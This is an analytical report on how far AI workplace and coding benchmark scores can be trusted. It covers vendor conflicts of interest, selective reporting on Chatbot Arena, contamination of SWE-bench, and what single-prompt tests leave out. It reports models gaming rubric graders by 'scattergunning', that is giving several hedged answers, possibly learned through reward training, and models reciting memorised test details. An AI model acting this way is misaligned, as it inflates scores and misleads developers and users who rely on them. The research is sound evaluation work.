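Mercor's main business is supplying training material. Its APEX-Agents leaderboard page also advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields, from the same network of experts. Beneath the scores on another benchmark page, Mercor invites developers to "source training data".

A low launch score helps a company like Mercor advertise the training tasks it sells. In January 2026, Mercor announced that no model was ready to replace a professional. That same month, it announced that training on fewer than 1,000 of its tasks had nearly doubled a model's score. Both statements can be true, and the second gives developers a reason to buy the tasks.

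There is good independent evidence that they do buy:

- The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* is based on the company's financial documents. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make AI models. It named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to investors as top customers.
- Most of the people who discussed prices with Barber and Denain put a single task at between $200 and $2,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. One employee of a task-building company estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.
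- The same interviewers cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on simulated environments within a year. They identify office work as a major area of growth.
- EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate by Forbes that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies.

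At those prices, a set the size of Mercor's 1,928 tasks would cost between about $0.4 million and $3.9 million, which any large developer could afford. The prices are also plausible given what the writers earn. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, or $2,000 for five hours of work.

These sums cover more than look-alike tasks, since Mercor's revenue includes other work, such as grading models' answers, and the Forbes estimate covers data labelling in general. But Mercor is investing in look-alike tasks, and in July it bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026).

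There is no sign that Mercor has rigged a score for a customer. It withdrew or withheld scores in July even though its customers include the leading developers, and it put the tasks and test software online for anyone to check. But the test and the training tasks share authors and conventions, so a developer that buys the training tasks learns what Mercor's experts expect, including how much detail belongs in a memo. Its model could then outscore an equally capable model whose developer didn't buy them.

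For an older benchmark, Mercor released 100 cases that anyone could train on (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025, *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)*). The same people wrote these and the 400 hidden cases, using the same process. Mercor could make its current leaderboard easier to interpret by marking which developers had bought tasks of the same kind as those in the test.

Other publishers besides Mercor have conflicts of interest. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the Remote Labor Index, also sells training data, and OpenAI created GDPval and competes on it.

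### Two answers to one question

In July 2026, Mercor discovered the habit of giving several answers to a question that has only one. Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning". A typical criterion in the original rubrics requires only that the reply state a particular figure. In the Kenvue task, the judge therefore marks the criterion as met when a reply gives a P/E ratio of 32.38, even if it also gives a second ratio based on different earnings.

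Giving two answers instead of one helps even more when a task has several criteria. Suppose a model's first choice for each figure has a 60% chance of matching the rubric and its second choice has a 25% chance. Giving both raises the chance of meeting each criterion from 60% to 85%. With four independent criteria, the chance of passing the whole task rises from 13% to 52%, though the model is no better at choosing the right figure.

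Some of the original tasks did leave the choice open, and a careful junior analyst who couldn't ask a question might well show both versions. Bennett and colleagues accept that this can be correct in such cases, but a banker would normally choose one set of figures before handing in a valuation. A client who receives two valuations without a recommendation still has to choose between them, which is the hardest part of the job.

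Mercor clarified the tasks and replaced the judge. Its staff labelled 1,407 grading decisions by hand to build the new judge. They used an automatic method to refine the judge's instructions and tested it on 354 decisions they had set aside. The new judge gives zero for any criterion on which the model hedges, and it matched the correct labels more often than human graders did on average.

The agents' instructions also changed, and now define scattergunning and warn that it scores zero. Newer models mostly avoided penalties when given this warning, but this doesn't show how they behave without it. A firm that doesn't give its agent the warning may see more hedging than the leaderboard suggests.

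Bennett and colleagues don't say where the habit of hedging came from. Reinforcement learning could easily produce it without anyone intending it, since a model trained on rubrics of this type earns more reward when it hedges. Barber and Denain's interviewees said their top concern when judging the quality of training tasks was this kind of problem, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task.

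Hedging could also have affected Mercor's own training results. In February, Foody and colleagues noticed that their trained model's final answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. They called the increase moderate and took it as a sign that the model was "not just scattergunning information". But length is a weak check for hedging, because adding a second figure takes only a few words. The September study used the original 480 tasks and gives no count of hedged answers, so some of the 11-point gain may come from hedging. The improvement on Terminal-Bench can't have come from hedging, because its tests check finished work on a computer.

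### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

The best-documented case of selective reporting is on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many versions of a model there under anonymous names, but only the version they chose to release received a public score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The Decoder reports that Amazon had seven. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor, but they supported their argument with an experiment.

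Their argument is statistical. A rating based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the best of several ratings is likely to be a lucky one. If *β̂₁* to *β̂ₙ* are the measured ratings of *n* similar versions, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

The highest rating among several versions is, on average, above the rating that any one version would get. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. When they submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, the two scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

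Arena replied, correctly, that the two copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. But this doesn't answer the argument, because a developer who picks the best result benefits from that chance variation. The margins were about 20 points either way. If Meta's 27 versions had been identical, with similar margins, luck alone would have put the best one about 20 points too high.

Arena itself estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and more votes would make each rating more precise. Arena was right to object to the much larger figures from a simulation by Singh and colleagues, because they had chosen how much the simulated versions differed. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

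Arena also points out that the bias disappears as people cast new votes on the released model. A fixed benchmark lacks this protection. If a developer tries ten versions on the 240 public tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1 and releases the one that happens to suit those tasks best, that version will still have an advantage when Mercor runs the same tasks again.

Besides picking the luckiest version, Meta customized the Llama 4 model that it entered on Arena's leaderboard. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that the ordinary version scored much worse. It also reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different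 benchmarks.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a privately tested model has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the public release. A developer who gets a score before release must confirm in writing that the public will receive the same model, and Arena removes the score if it finds a difference. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

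Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' main recommendation to publish every private result and limit how many versions a developer can test privately at once, for example to three. Its more recent policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately and withdraw them.

### Documented practices and suspicions

For workplace benchmarks, there is much less public evidence of what any one developer did. For example, there is no documented case of a developer training on Mercor's test tasks, although the tasks are public and Mercor's ban on training can't physically stop anyone. Mercor states on its leaderboard page both that the full task set "stays private" and that the entire dataset is open, and the second statement is accurate. The dataset for version 1.1 is also public, and much of its material had already been online since January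 because Mercor selected and revised tasks from the original set.

In *AI 数据公司凶猛*, an article about training data vendors on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Huang and Wang (2026) mention unconfirmed reports that companies buy questions to climb leaderboards, but they don't name any developer that does this. They also report that AI companies have started to measure whether purchased data improves their models, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess.

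| Practice | Documented | Suspected or merely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike training for APEX-Agents | Mercor and its partner Applied Compute, on open-weight models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are Mercor customers |
| Hedged answers | Several models on the original APEX-Agents, which Mercor did not name | That any developer encouraged it deliberately |
| Private testing of many versions | Meta, Google and Amazon, on Chatbot Arena | The same practice on public workplace tasks |
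| Presenting results from a special version | Meta, with Llama 4 | Other developers |
| Training on the test itself | No known case for APEX-Agents | Any developer, since the tasks are public |
| Buying questions to climb leaderboards | No named developer | Unnamed companies, in Chinese press reports |

The first row matters most for the scores in this field, and it is the hardest to settle. The fact that a developer is a Mercor customer doesn't prove that it trained on banking tasks, or that it did so to raise its APEX-Agents score. Sellers often can't tell how their customers use the tasks. The founder of one such company told Barber and Denain it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much its customers use them for reinforcement learning and how much to collect examples of good work.

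## Do the gains survive on tasks the models have not seen?

Developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders have to look for contamination in a model's behaviour. If a model has learned a benchmark's answers, it should do worse on new tasks of the same difficulty. Training on similar tasks is much harder to detect this way, because it helps with new tasks too.

### Ways to test for contamination

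The most direct method is to write a new set of tasks that matches the public one. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new set, GSM1k, matches GSM8K on features such as the number of steps in a solution. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both, but *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) notes that some models had accuracy gaps of up to 8%. The method only works if the two sets are equally hard, which is much easier to ensure for arithmetic than for legal memos.

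Researchers can also reword the old questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models lost an average of 7 points on 100 MMLU questions rewritten to refer to things indirectly. In law and in ethics they lost 19.8 points. But indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone, and each of the six subjects had only about 17 questions.

Another approach is to compare tasks from before and after a model's training data ends. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of data science code, has 904 tasks based on questions posted online before June 2024 and 96 based on later ones. Pass rates were 3.5% lower on average for the later tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 67.6% of the earlier tasks and 60.4% of the later ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 59.3% and 63.5%. With only 96 later tasks, each model's score on them has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance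 could explain both differences. Models released in 2026 had also probably seen many questions from after June 2024. Even with a better cutoff date, a lower score on newer tasks can't isolate the effect of memory, because the tasks themselves are different, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out.

Researchers can also test directly whether a model has seen a benchmark question before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test that hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Nobody can work out the exact wording of a wrong option from the question, so a model that reproduces it has very likely seen the question before.

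A successful probe shows that a model saw a question, but not that the model needed to remember it to answer correctly. Partial matches are harder to interpret, because a capable model might guess part of an option without having seen the question. In the MMLU study, this kind of probe flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions, while a text search found overlaps for 13.8%. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe produced many partial reconstructions but no exact ones.

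A probe that finds no contamination doesn't rule it out either. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies of a test from the training data can leave paraphrases, online discussions and synthetic examples that still point to the answers.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed those that seemed unfair.

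In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
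- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the report left out. For one task, the report describes one bug, but the tests cover two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These faults lowered scores, but OpenAI also found contamination, which raises them. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the report didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

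OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models had memorized, over 15 turns per task. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the task's ID and reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the code word for word. OpenAI published selected examples but not how many tasks each model had memorized, so we can't tell from the audit how many points came from memorization.

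The audit allows a rough check on later scores. About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The record in February was 80.9%, but Mercor now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.2%, so it must pass at least 73 of the 82 faulty tasks. A model could pass some of them by luck or by knowing a project's conventions, but it seems unlikely to meet that many unstated requirements without having seen some of the fixes.

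### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because its probes had found fewer and milder signs that models had memorized the tasks. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. In one broken task, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two. Some faults raise scores, because a weak test can pass an incomplete fix.

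*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a second version of Pro that is supposed to be cleaner and harder to game. Another alternative is DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks. Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so a model can't have learned the solutions from a project's history.

### The same bugs in unfamiliar code

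In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a better test of how much memory matters. They kept the SWE-bench Verified bugs but disguised the code around them. Their software reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. The name `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, for example. They then checked that the original bug was still there and that the rest of the program still worked.

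The disguise lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and the new names had the largest effect. Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks created after the models' release. On those tasks, the models needed more steps, but their Pass@1 didn't fall. The disguise therefore doesn't seem to make bugs harder to fix in general, so this comparison is the best evidence that familiarity had raised the original scores.

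However, a model can be familiar with a project without having memorized the answer to a task. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks from other projects. A model's familiarity with Django is useful to a company that uses Django, but a company with private code can't count on that benefit, so the disguised scores are a better guide for it. The four models were fairly small or old, such as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.1, so today's leading models might lose more or less.

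### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has more direct evidence from four base models, which haven't yet been trained to be useful assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and once copied a typo. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9%.

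To measure the effect, the researchers marked every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and the model dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points.

This adjustment greatly overstates what ERNIE gained from leaked questions, because it assumes that the model couldn't have answered any of them without having seen them. The published figures allow a fairer comparison, between the problems ERNIE recited and those it didn't. On GSM8K, it recited about 80% of the problems and scored about 92% on those, compared with about 86% on the rest. On HumanEval, it solved all six of the problems it hadn't recited. ERNIE may therefore have been able to solve most of the recited problems without memorising them. However, it may also have seen the problems it didn't recite, so its true gain could be larger than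 these gaps.

The same researchers repeated two studies of finished agents. In the first, they ran two agents on 89 DeepSWE tasks and on versions whose requirements or starting code other researchers had altered. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks had no disguised control set, so we don't know how much harder the changes made them.

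In the second, they checked whether agents stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and the older Kimi K3 did so on 1. In one music task, K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the tests used, though it could have learned similar ranges from harmony textbooks. When researchers in the original study edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain by general knowledge.

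### Mercor's extended benchmarks

Almost all of these studies cover software and exam questions. The main comparison that includes office work comes from Mercor, which has written new tasks for ten public benchmarks and lists scores on both the original and the new tasks. Some of its results from autumn 2026 are below.

| Benchmark | New tasks | Model | Public score | Extended score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
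| GDPval | 132 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | −12.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% | −17.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% | −0.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 99 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.5% | 47.5% | −36.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 100 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.4% | 67.7% | −27.7 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 89 | GLM-5.3 | 78.0% | 76.8% | −1.2 |
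| Humanity's Last Exam | 447 | Claude Opus 5 | 52.0% | 61.0% | +9.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 447 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.9% | 70.7% | +25.8 |

The extended score for SWE-bench Verified must leave out the public tasks, although its name suggests that it covers the public and new tasks together. Fable 5 passes 95.9% of the 500 public tasks, so it would score 87% on the combined set even if it failed all 50 new ones. Its extended score is 78.7%, which matches 118 passes in 150 runs, or three runs of each new task.

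Mercor says its experts built the new tasks, but it doesn't seem to have published how they wrote them or whether they matched them to the old ones for difficulty. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data*, a catalogue of training tasks, describes a set called SWEBench Ext. as "harder" than SWE-bench and says it covers seven programming languages, whereas the public tasks are all in Python. It also says Mercor built its Terminal-Bench tasks "to stay hard as models improve". The address of the extended SWE-bench leaderboard contains the words "ots held out", so the 50 tasks probably come from this off-the-shelf stock. If so, at least part of the drop in scores comes from harder tasks.

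On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 5 scored 9 points higher on new questions than on the old ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored almost 26 points higher. Memorising the old questions can't explain these gains, so the new questions must have been easier for the models or the grading more generous. If a change of questions can raise a score by that much, it can also lower one by 12 or 17 points without any contamination.

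### Comparing two models' drops

Comparing two models on the same pair of sets gets around some of this problem. If the new tasks are harder by the same amount for both models, the extra difficulty cancels out when we subtract one drop from the other. For Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on SWE-bench Verified, this gives

(95.9 − 78.7) − (82.9 − 82.7) = 17.2 − 0.2 = 17.0 points

DeepSeek's model did as well on the new tasks as on the old, so extra difficulty alone can't easily explain why Fable 5 did so much worse on the new ones. Fable 5 may have remembered what the hidden tests required on some of the old tasks. OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of those tasks, and a model that solved all the others but none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. DeepSeek's model scored just below that, at 82.9%. Fable 5 scored 95.9%, so it must have passed at least 61 of the faulty tasks.

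Chance is another possible explanation. The new set has only 50 tasks, so the margin of error on the 17-point difference would be about 16 points if the models' results were independent. The true margin is probably smaller, since models tend to fail the same tasks. But this pair also has one of the largest contrasts on the leaderboard, and contrasts chosen for their size tend to be exaggerated by chance.

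The programming languages could matter too. DeepSeek's model leads Mercor's list for SWE-bench Multilingual with 98.2%, two points ahead of Opus 5, but trails Opus 5 by more than 10 points on the Python tasks. If the 50 new tasks cover seven languages, they may suit DeepSeek's model better.

A developer could also have bought tasks similar to the 50 that Mercor held back, and a model trained on them would have an advantage on those 50. Mercor's catalogue offers 12,000 such tasks for SWE-bench alone, and Mercor doesn't say who bought them.

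A small drop on one benchmark does not show that a model's gains hold up in general. On SWE Atlas, a set of questions about code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 53.5% to 36.7%, the largest drop among the five models listed. The model also lost 13 points on the altered DeepSWE tasks.

Mercor could settle much of this by running older models on both sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 came out before GDPval, so it can't have been trained on the published tasks. If it also scores about 12 points lower on the new tasks, they are harder, and there is no reason to suspect contamination or training aimed at GDPval in Opus 5.5. If it scores the same on both, either one becomes a much more likely explanation for Opus 5.5's drop.

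### Newer models gain more on the new tasks

Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval and Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified both improved on Opus 4.8 by more on the new tasks than on the public ones. In earlier versions of its GDPval leaderboard, Mercor listed Opus 4.8 at 84.5% on the public tasks and 58.9% on the new ones. Opus 5.5 scores 3.8 points higher on the public tasks and 16.9 points higher on the new ones. On SWE-bench Verified, Mercor listed Opus 4.8 at 88.5% on the public tasks and 63.3% on the new ones. Opus 5 gained 5.0 points on the public tasks and 18.7 on the new ones.

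Scores rose more on new tasks than on public ones. If these models had improved mainly by memorising the public tasks, the public scores would have risen more. Part of the difference arises because the public scores had little room left to rise. But the gains on new tasks are also larger when measured in odds, which partly allow for this. On GDPval, the odds rose 1.4-fold on public tasks and 2.2-fold on new ones. On SWE-bench Verified, they rose 1.9-fold on public tasks and 2.6-fold on new ones.

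Some of this improvement may come from training on tasks that resemble the benchmark's, especially if Anthropic bought such tasks, so it may not extend beyond the kinds of task that Mercor writes.

Mercor has a commercial interest in low scores here too, because it offers training tasks modelled on GDPval, Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp and SWE-bench. The higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam are evidence that it doesn't publish only drops. But nobody outside Mercor seems to have repeated the comparisons, and GDPval and APEX-Agents have no independent equivalent.

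### Private tests, fresh tasks and bans on training

Keeping a test private is the strongest protection against contamination, although hidden tests in an earlier study became saturated about as often as public ones. As with FrontierMath, secrecy mainly makes the score more believable. On APEX-1, an older Mercor benchmark with 400 hidden cases in banking, consulting, law and medicine, the best score rose from 67.0% in late 2025 (GPT-5) to 81.1% now (Gemini 4 Argon). Even if the grading has changed slightly, leaked answers are unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

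Private tests have drawbacks too. Outsiders can't check them for the kind of faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench, so they have to trust whoever owns the test. They also aren't completely secret, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the tasks to its developer's servers.

Benchmark makers can also keep replacing the tasks. SWE-rebench, the source of the later tasks in Chen and colleagues' study, regularly adds new bug reports. But each batch is small and may be harder or easier than the last, so the makers need to run some of the same models on both to compare them. At the prices Barber and Denain reported, 132 new professional tasks would cost about $26,000 to $264,000, which is small compared with what developers spend on training.

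Bans on training are the weakest protection. Mercor forbids training on APEX-Agents 1.1 and asks web crawlers to stay away, but anyone who accepts the conditions can download the reference answers. OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers protect posted datasets, for example with a password, and that developers strictly filter out training files containing canary strings, unique pieces of text that mark test files. Neither measure stops someone from discussing a task on a website that a developer later uses for training.

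Developers can also check their own scores. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and excluded the suspicious ones before reporting results for Opus 4.7. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, would require every leaderboard to publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. This would take little effort and would have exposed the problems with SWE-bench Verified much earlier.

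### How much of the progress holds?

On SWE-bench Verified, which has the longest record, the top score rose 62.7 points, from 33.2% in August 2024 to 95.9% for Fable 5. If the 2024 model would also have scored 33.2% on Mercor's new tasks, Fable 5's 78.7% on them would be a rise of 45.5 points, or 73% of the published rise. The same calculation gives 54% for Opus 4.8, which had the largest drop of the models listed, and almost 100% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If the new tasks are harder, as Mercor's catalogue suggests, the 2024 model would have scored lower on them and more of the progress would be real.

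Any estimate of how much of the gain on APEX-Agents would survive on new tasks has to rely on data from another benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on version 1.1, and the January leader would have scored about 47%, according to the earlier estimate. The January model can't have trained on these tasks, which weren't yet public, so only Argon's score needs adjusting. On GDPval, Argon scores 9.5 points lower on the new tasks than on the public ones. If it lost as much on new APEX-Agents tasks, about 73% of its 35-point lead over the January model would remain. If it lost 17.9 points, the largest drop among the current GDPval leaders, about half would remain.

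These estimates are probably too low because they treat the whole drop as contamination. A fair guess is that at least three-quarters of the improvement on these benchmarks would carry over to new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Mercor, which has a catalogue of 2,620 tasks in the same format as APEX-Agents, could measure this for that benchmark by running the leading models, and a few from before January 2026, on tasks that no customer has bought.

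## What parts of a job do these tests leave out?

Even if most of the improvement on workplace benchmarks carries over to new tasks of the same kind, much of a job may consist of other tasks. A benchmark can leave out an occupation entirely, or include it but leave out the parts that don't fit into a prompt and a folder of files, such as working out what a client wants or chasing a colleague for an answer.

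### Which occupations have tests

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, to the US labor market. They used O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in 1,016 occupations. A language model matched a sample of the benchmark tasks to O\*NET's job families and skills. On 90 examples that two people also checked, agreement was about 90%.

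Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of US employment. Three other fields have very few benchmark tasks, even though most of their work is digital.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think benchmark makers favor tasks that are easy to describe and to check automatically, such as programming tasks. Benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together make up less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

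The study's overall coverage figures look better, at 56.5% of job families (which matches 13 of 23) and 85.4% of skills (which matches 35 of 41). But a family seems to count as covered if even one task belongs to it. GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 11 families, and no other benchmark in the study covers more.

Some of the gaps have narrowed since March. The 0.3% share is about 60 of the 19,179 examples in the comparison, while Harvey LAB, released two months later, has 1,749 legal tasks. APEX-Agents was also not among the 43 benchmarks. If there are hardly any tests of management, we have little evidence that AI systems manage either well or badly.

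Even when a test covers an occupation, it covers only some of the hours people work. In Mercor's survey of 227 professionals, core activities took up 47% of their working time. If an agent could do all of that core work instantly, but nothing else, a 40-hour week would shrink to about 21 hours. Each professional could then handle nearly twice as much work, but the firm would still need them. The survey doesn't show that AI would do badly at the other 53%, some of which may well be easier than the core work, but a high score on core tasks isn't evidence of how well AI would do the rest.

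### What a single prompt leaves out

Hua and Lian compare these tests to a case interview, in which a job candidate solves a business problem using materials the interviewer built around the question. An employee, by contrast, works with company records and databases that existed long before the task, and can see and change only what the position allows.

In the Kenvue task from APEX-Agents, someone else has already decided that the P/E ratio is worth knowing, which valuation to take the share price from, and which year's accounts to use. The agent isn't allowed to ask about these choices, and nobody interrupts it with a more urgent request. Its work ends when it submits a number, whereas a real analyst might later have to defend that number to a client.

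Brand and Burnham point out that in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets one fixed prompt, works alone and hands in one set of outputs. At work, people often need several conversations to find out what a client wants, and they have to keep their company's policies and strategy in mind. Leaving this out matters least for the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers usually know little about a client's business. But a freelancer can still send a draft and ask whether it is on the right track.

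Testing one task at a time also leaves out the effect of a full workload. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that when three agent systems were working on many tasks at once, their completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of tasks rose from 12 to 46. These systems completed few tasks even when they had only 12, so stronger ones might lose less.

The grader may also check only part of what the agent hands in. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na et al., 2026) gives an example from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark. The agent must write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list, so a script that uploaded invented users would pass.

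One study found that altered data could pass every test in 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type. This doesn't show that any model exploited the gap, so we can't say how much it raised scores. The gap is also easy to fix. On the upload task, one extra check caught all three altered scripts tested.

Hua and colleagues take a different view of work that the benchmark never claimed to test. In a GDPval task about managing a grant, for example, signing off the document and filing it belong to the wider process, so leaving them out doesn't make the score wrong, though it does limit what anyone can conclude from the score. A manager who signs off a report is answerable if it turns out to be wrong. A simulation could add a sign-off button, but it couldn't make the agent answerable, so a person at the company would still have to be.

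### Epoch AI's case against full automation

Given these omissions, Brand and Burnham predicted in February 2026 that if models reached very high scores on all three benchmarks, professionals would spend less time doing tasks by hand and more time planning work, delegating it to AI and checking the results. They compared this to how coding agents had already changed programming. They expected systems with better scores to be more useful as assistants for isolated tasks, but not to replace whole jobs.

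A test in which the agent can't ask questions can't show whether it would ask good ones. But the prediction holds only if models will be worse at the untested parts of the job than at the tested ones. Two benchmarks from late 2026 do test some of those parts.

### A simulated day at the office

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) puts agents through 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each at a different company. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It handles routine duties while running a project across several departments, and only its colleagues can complete some parts of the project. New events arrive during the day, so the agent has to change its plans without dropping work it has already started.

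Software checks whether the agent got the required results on time and whether it did anything forbidden. A day counts as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and took no prohibited action. Few of the benchmarks discussed so far would fail an agent that did all the work but took a prohibited action.

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, or 39 of 56. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, or 31 days. Thirteen of the 18 models solved less than 20%, or at most 11 days each. With only 56 days, the margin of error on the top score is about 12 points, which is much smaller than Fable 5.2's lead over most of the other models.

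All-or-nothing grading magnifies small differences in reliability, as it does on APEX-Agents. If each day had ten separate responsibilities, a model that handled each one correctly 85% of the time would get everything right on about 20% of days, and one that was right 96.5% of the time would do so on about 70%. The weaker models may have done most of each day's work correctly, though a manager would still have had to find their mistakes.

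### A simulated software company

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests coding agents in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, using 101 assignments, each in a different real software project. Most coding benchmarks start with a written description of what to fix or build, but here the agent gets a short handoff and has to work out the rest from colleagues and company records, which sometimes conflict.

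According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), the handoff averages just over 200 words, and the missing requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues. The agent has eight hours to find these requirements, write and test the code, and leave a note about what it has done. The assignments are large, with reference solutions that add an average of almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

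Private tests then check the code, which gives two measures. The first is the share of "fail-to-pass" tests that the agent's code passes. These tests fail on the old code and should pass once the new work is in place. The second is the share of assignments on which the code passes every required test.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
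| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 (1.0%) |

None of the other eight models completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly ever wrote to its colleagues, so it obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

On average, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about an item to the colleague responsible for that item. But it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues knew. One reason is that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait, and in 153 of 450 such cases it never followed up.

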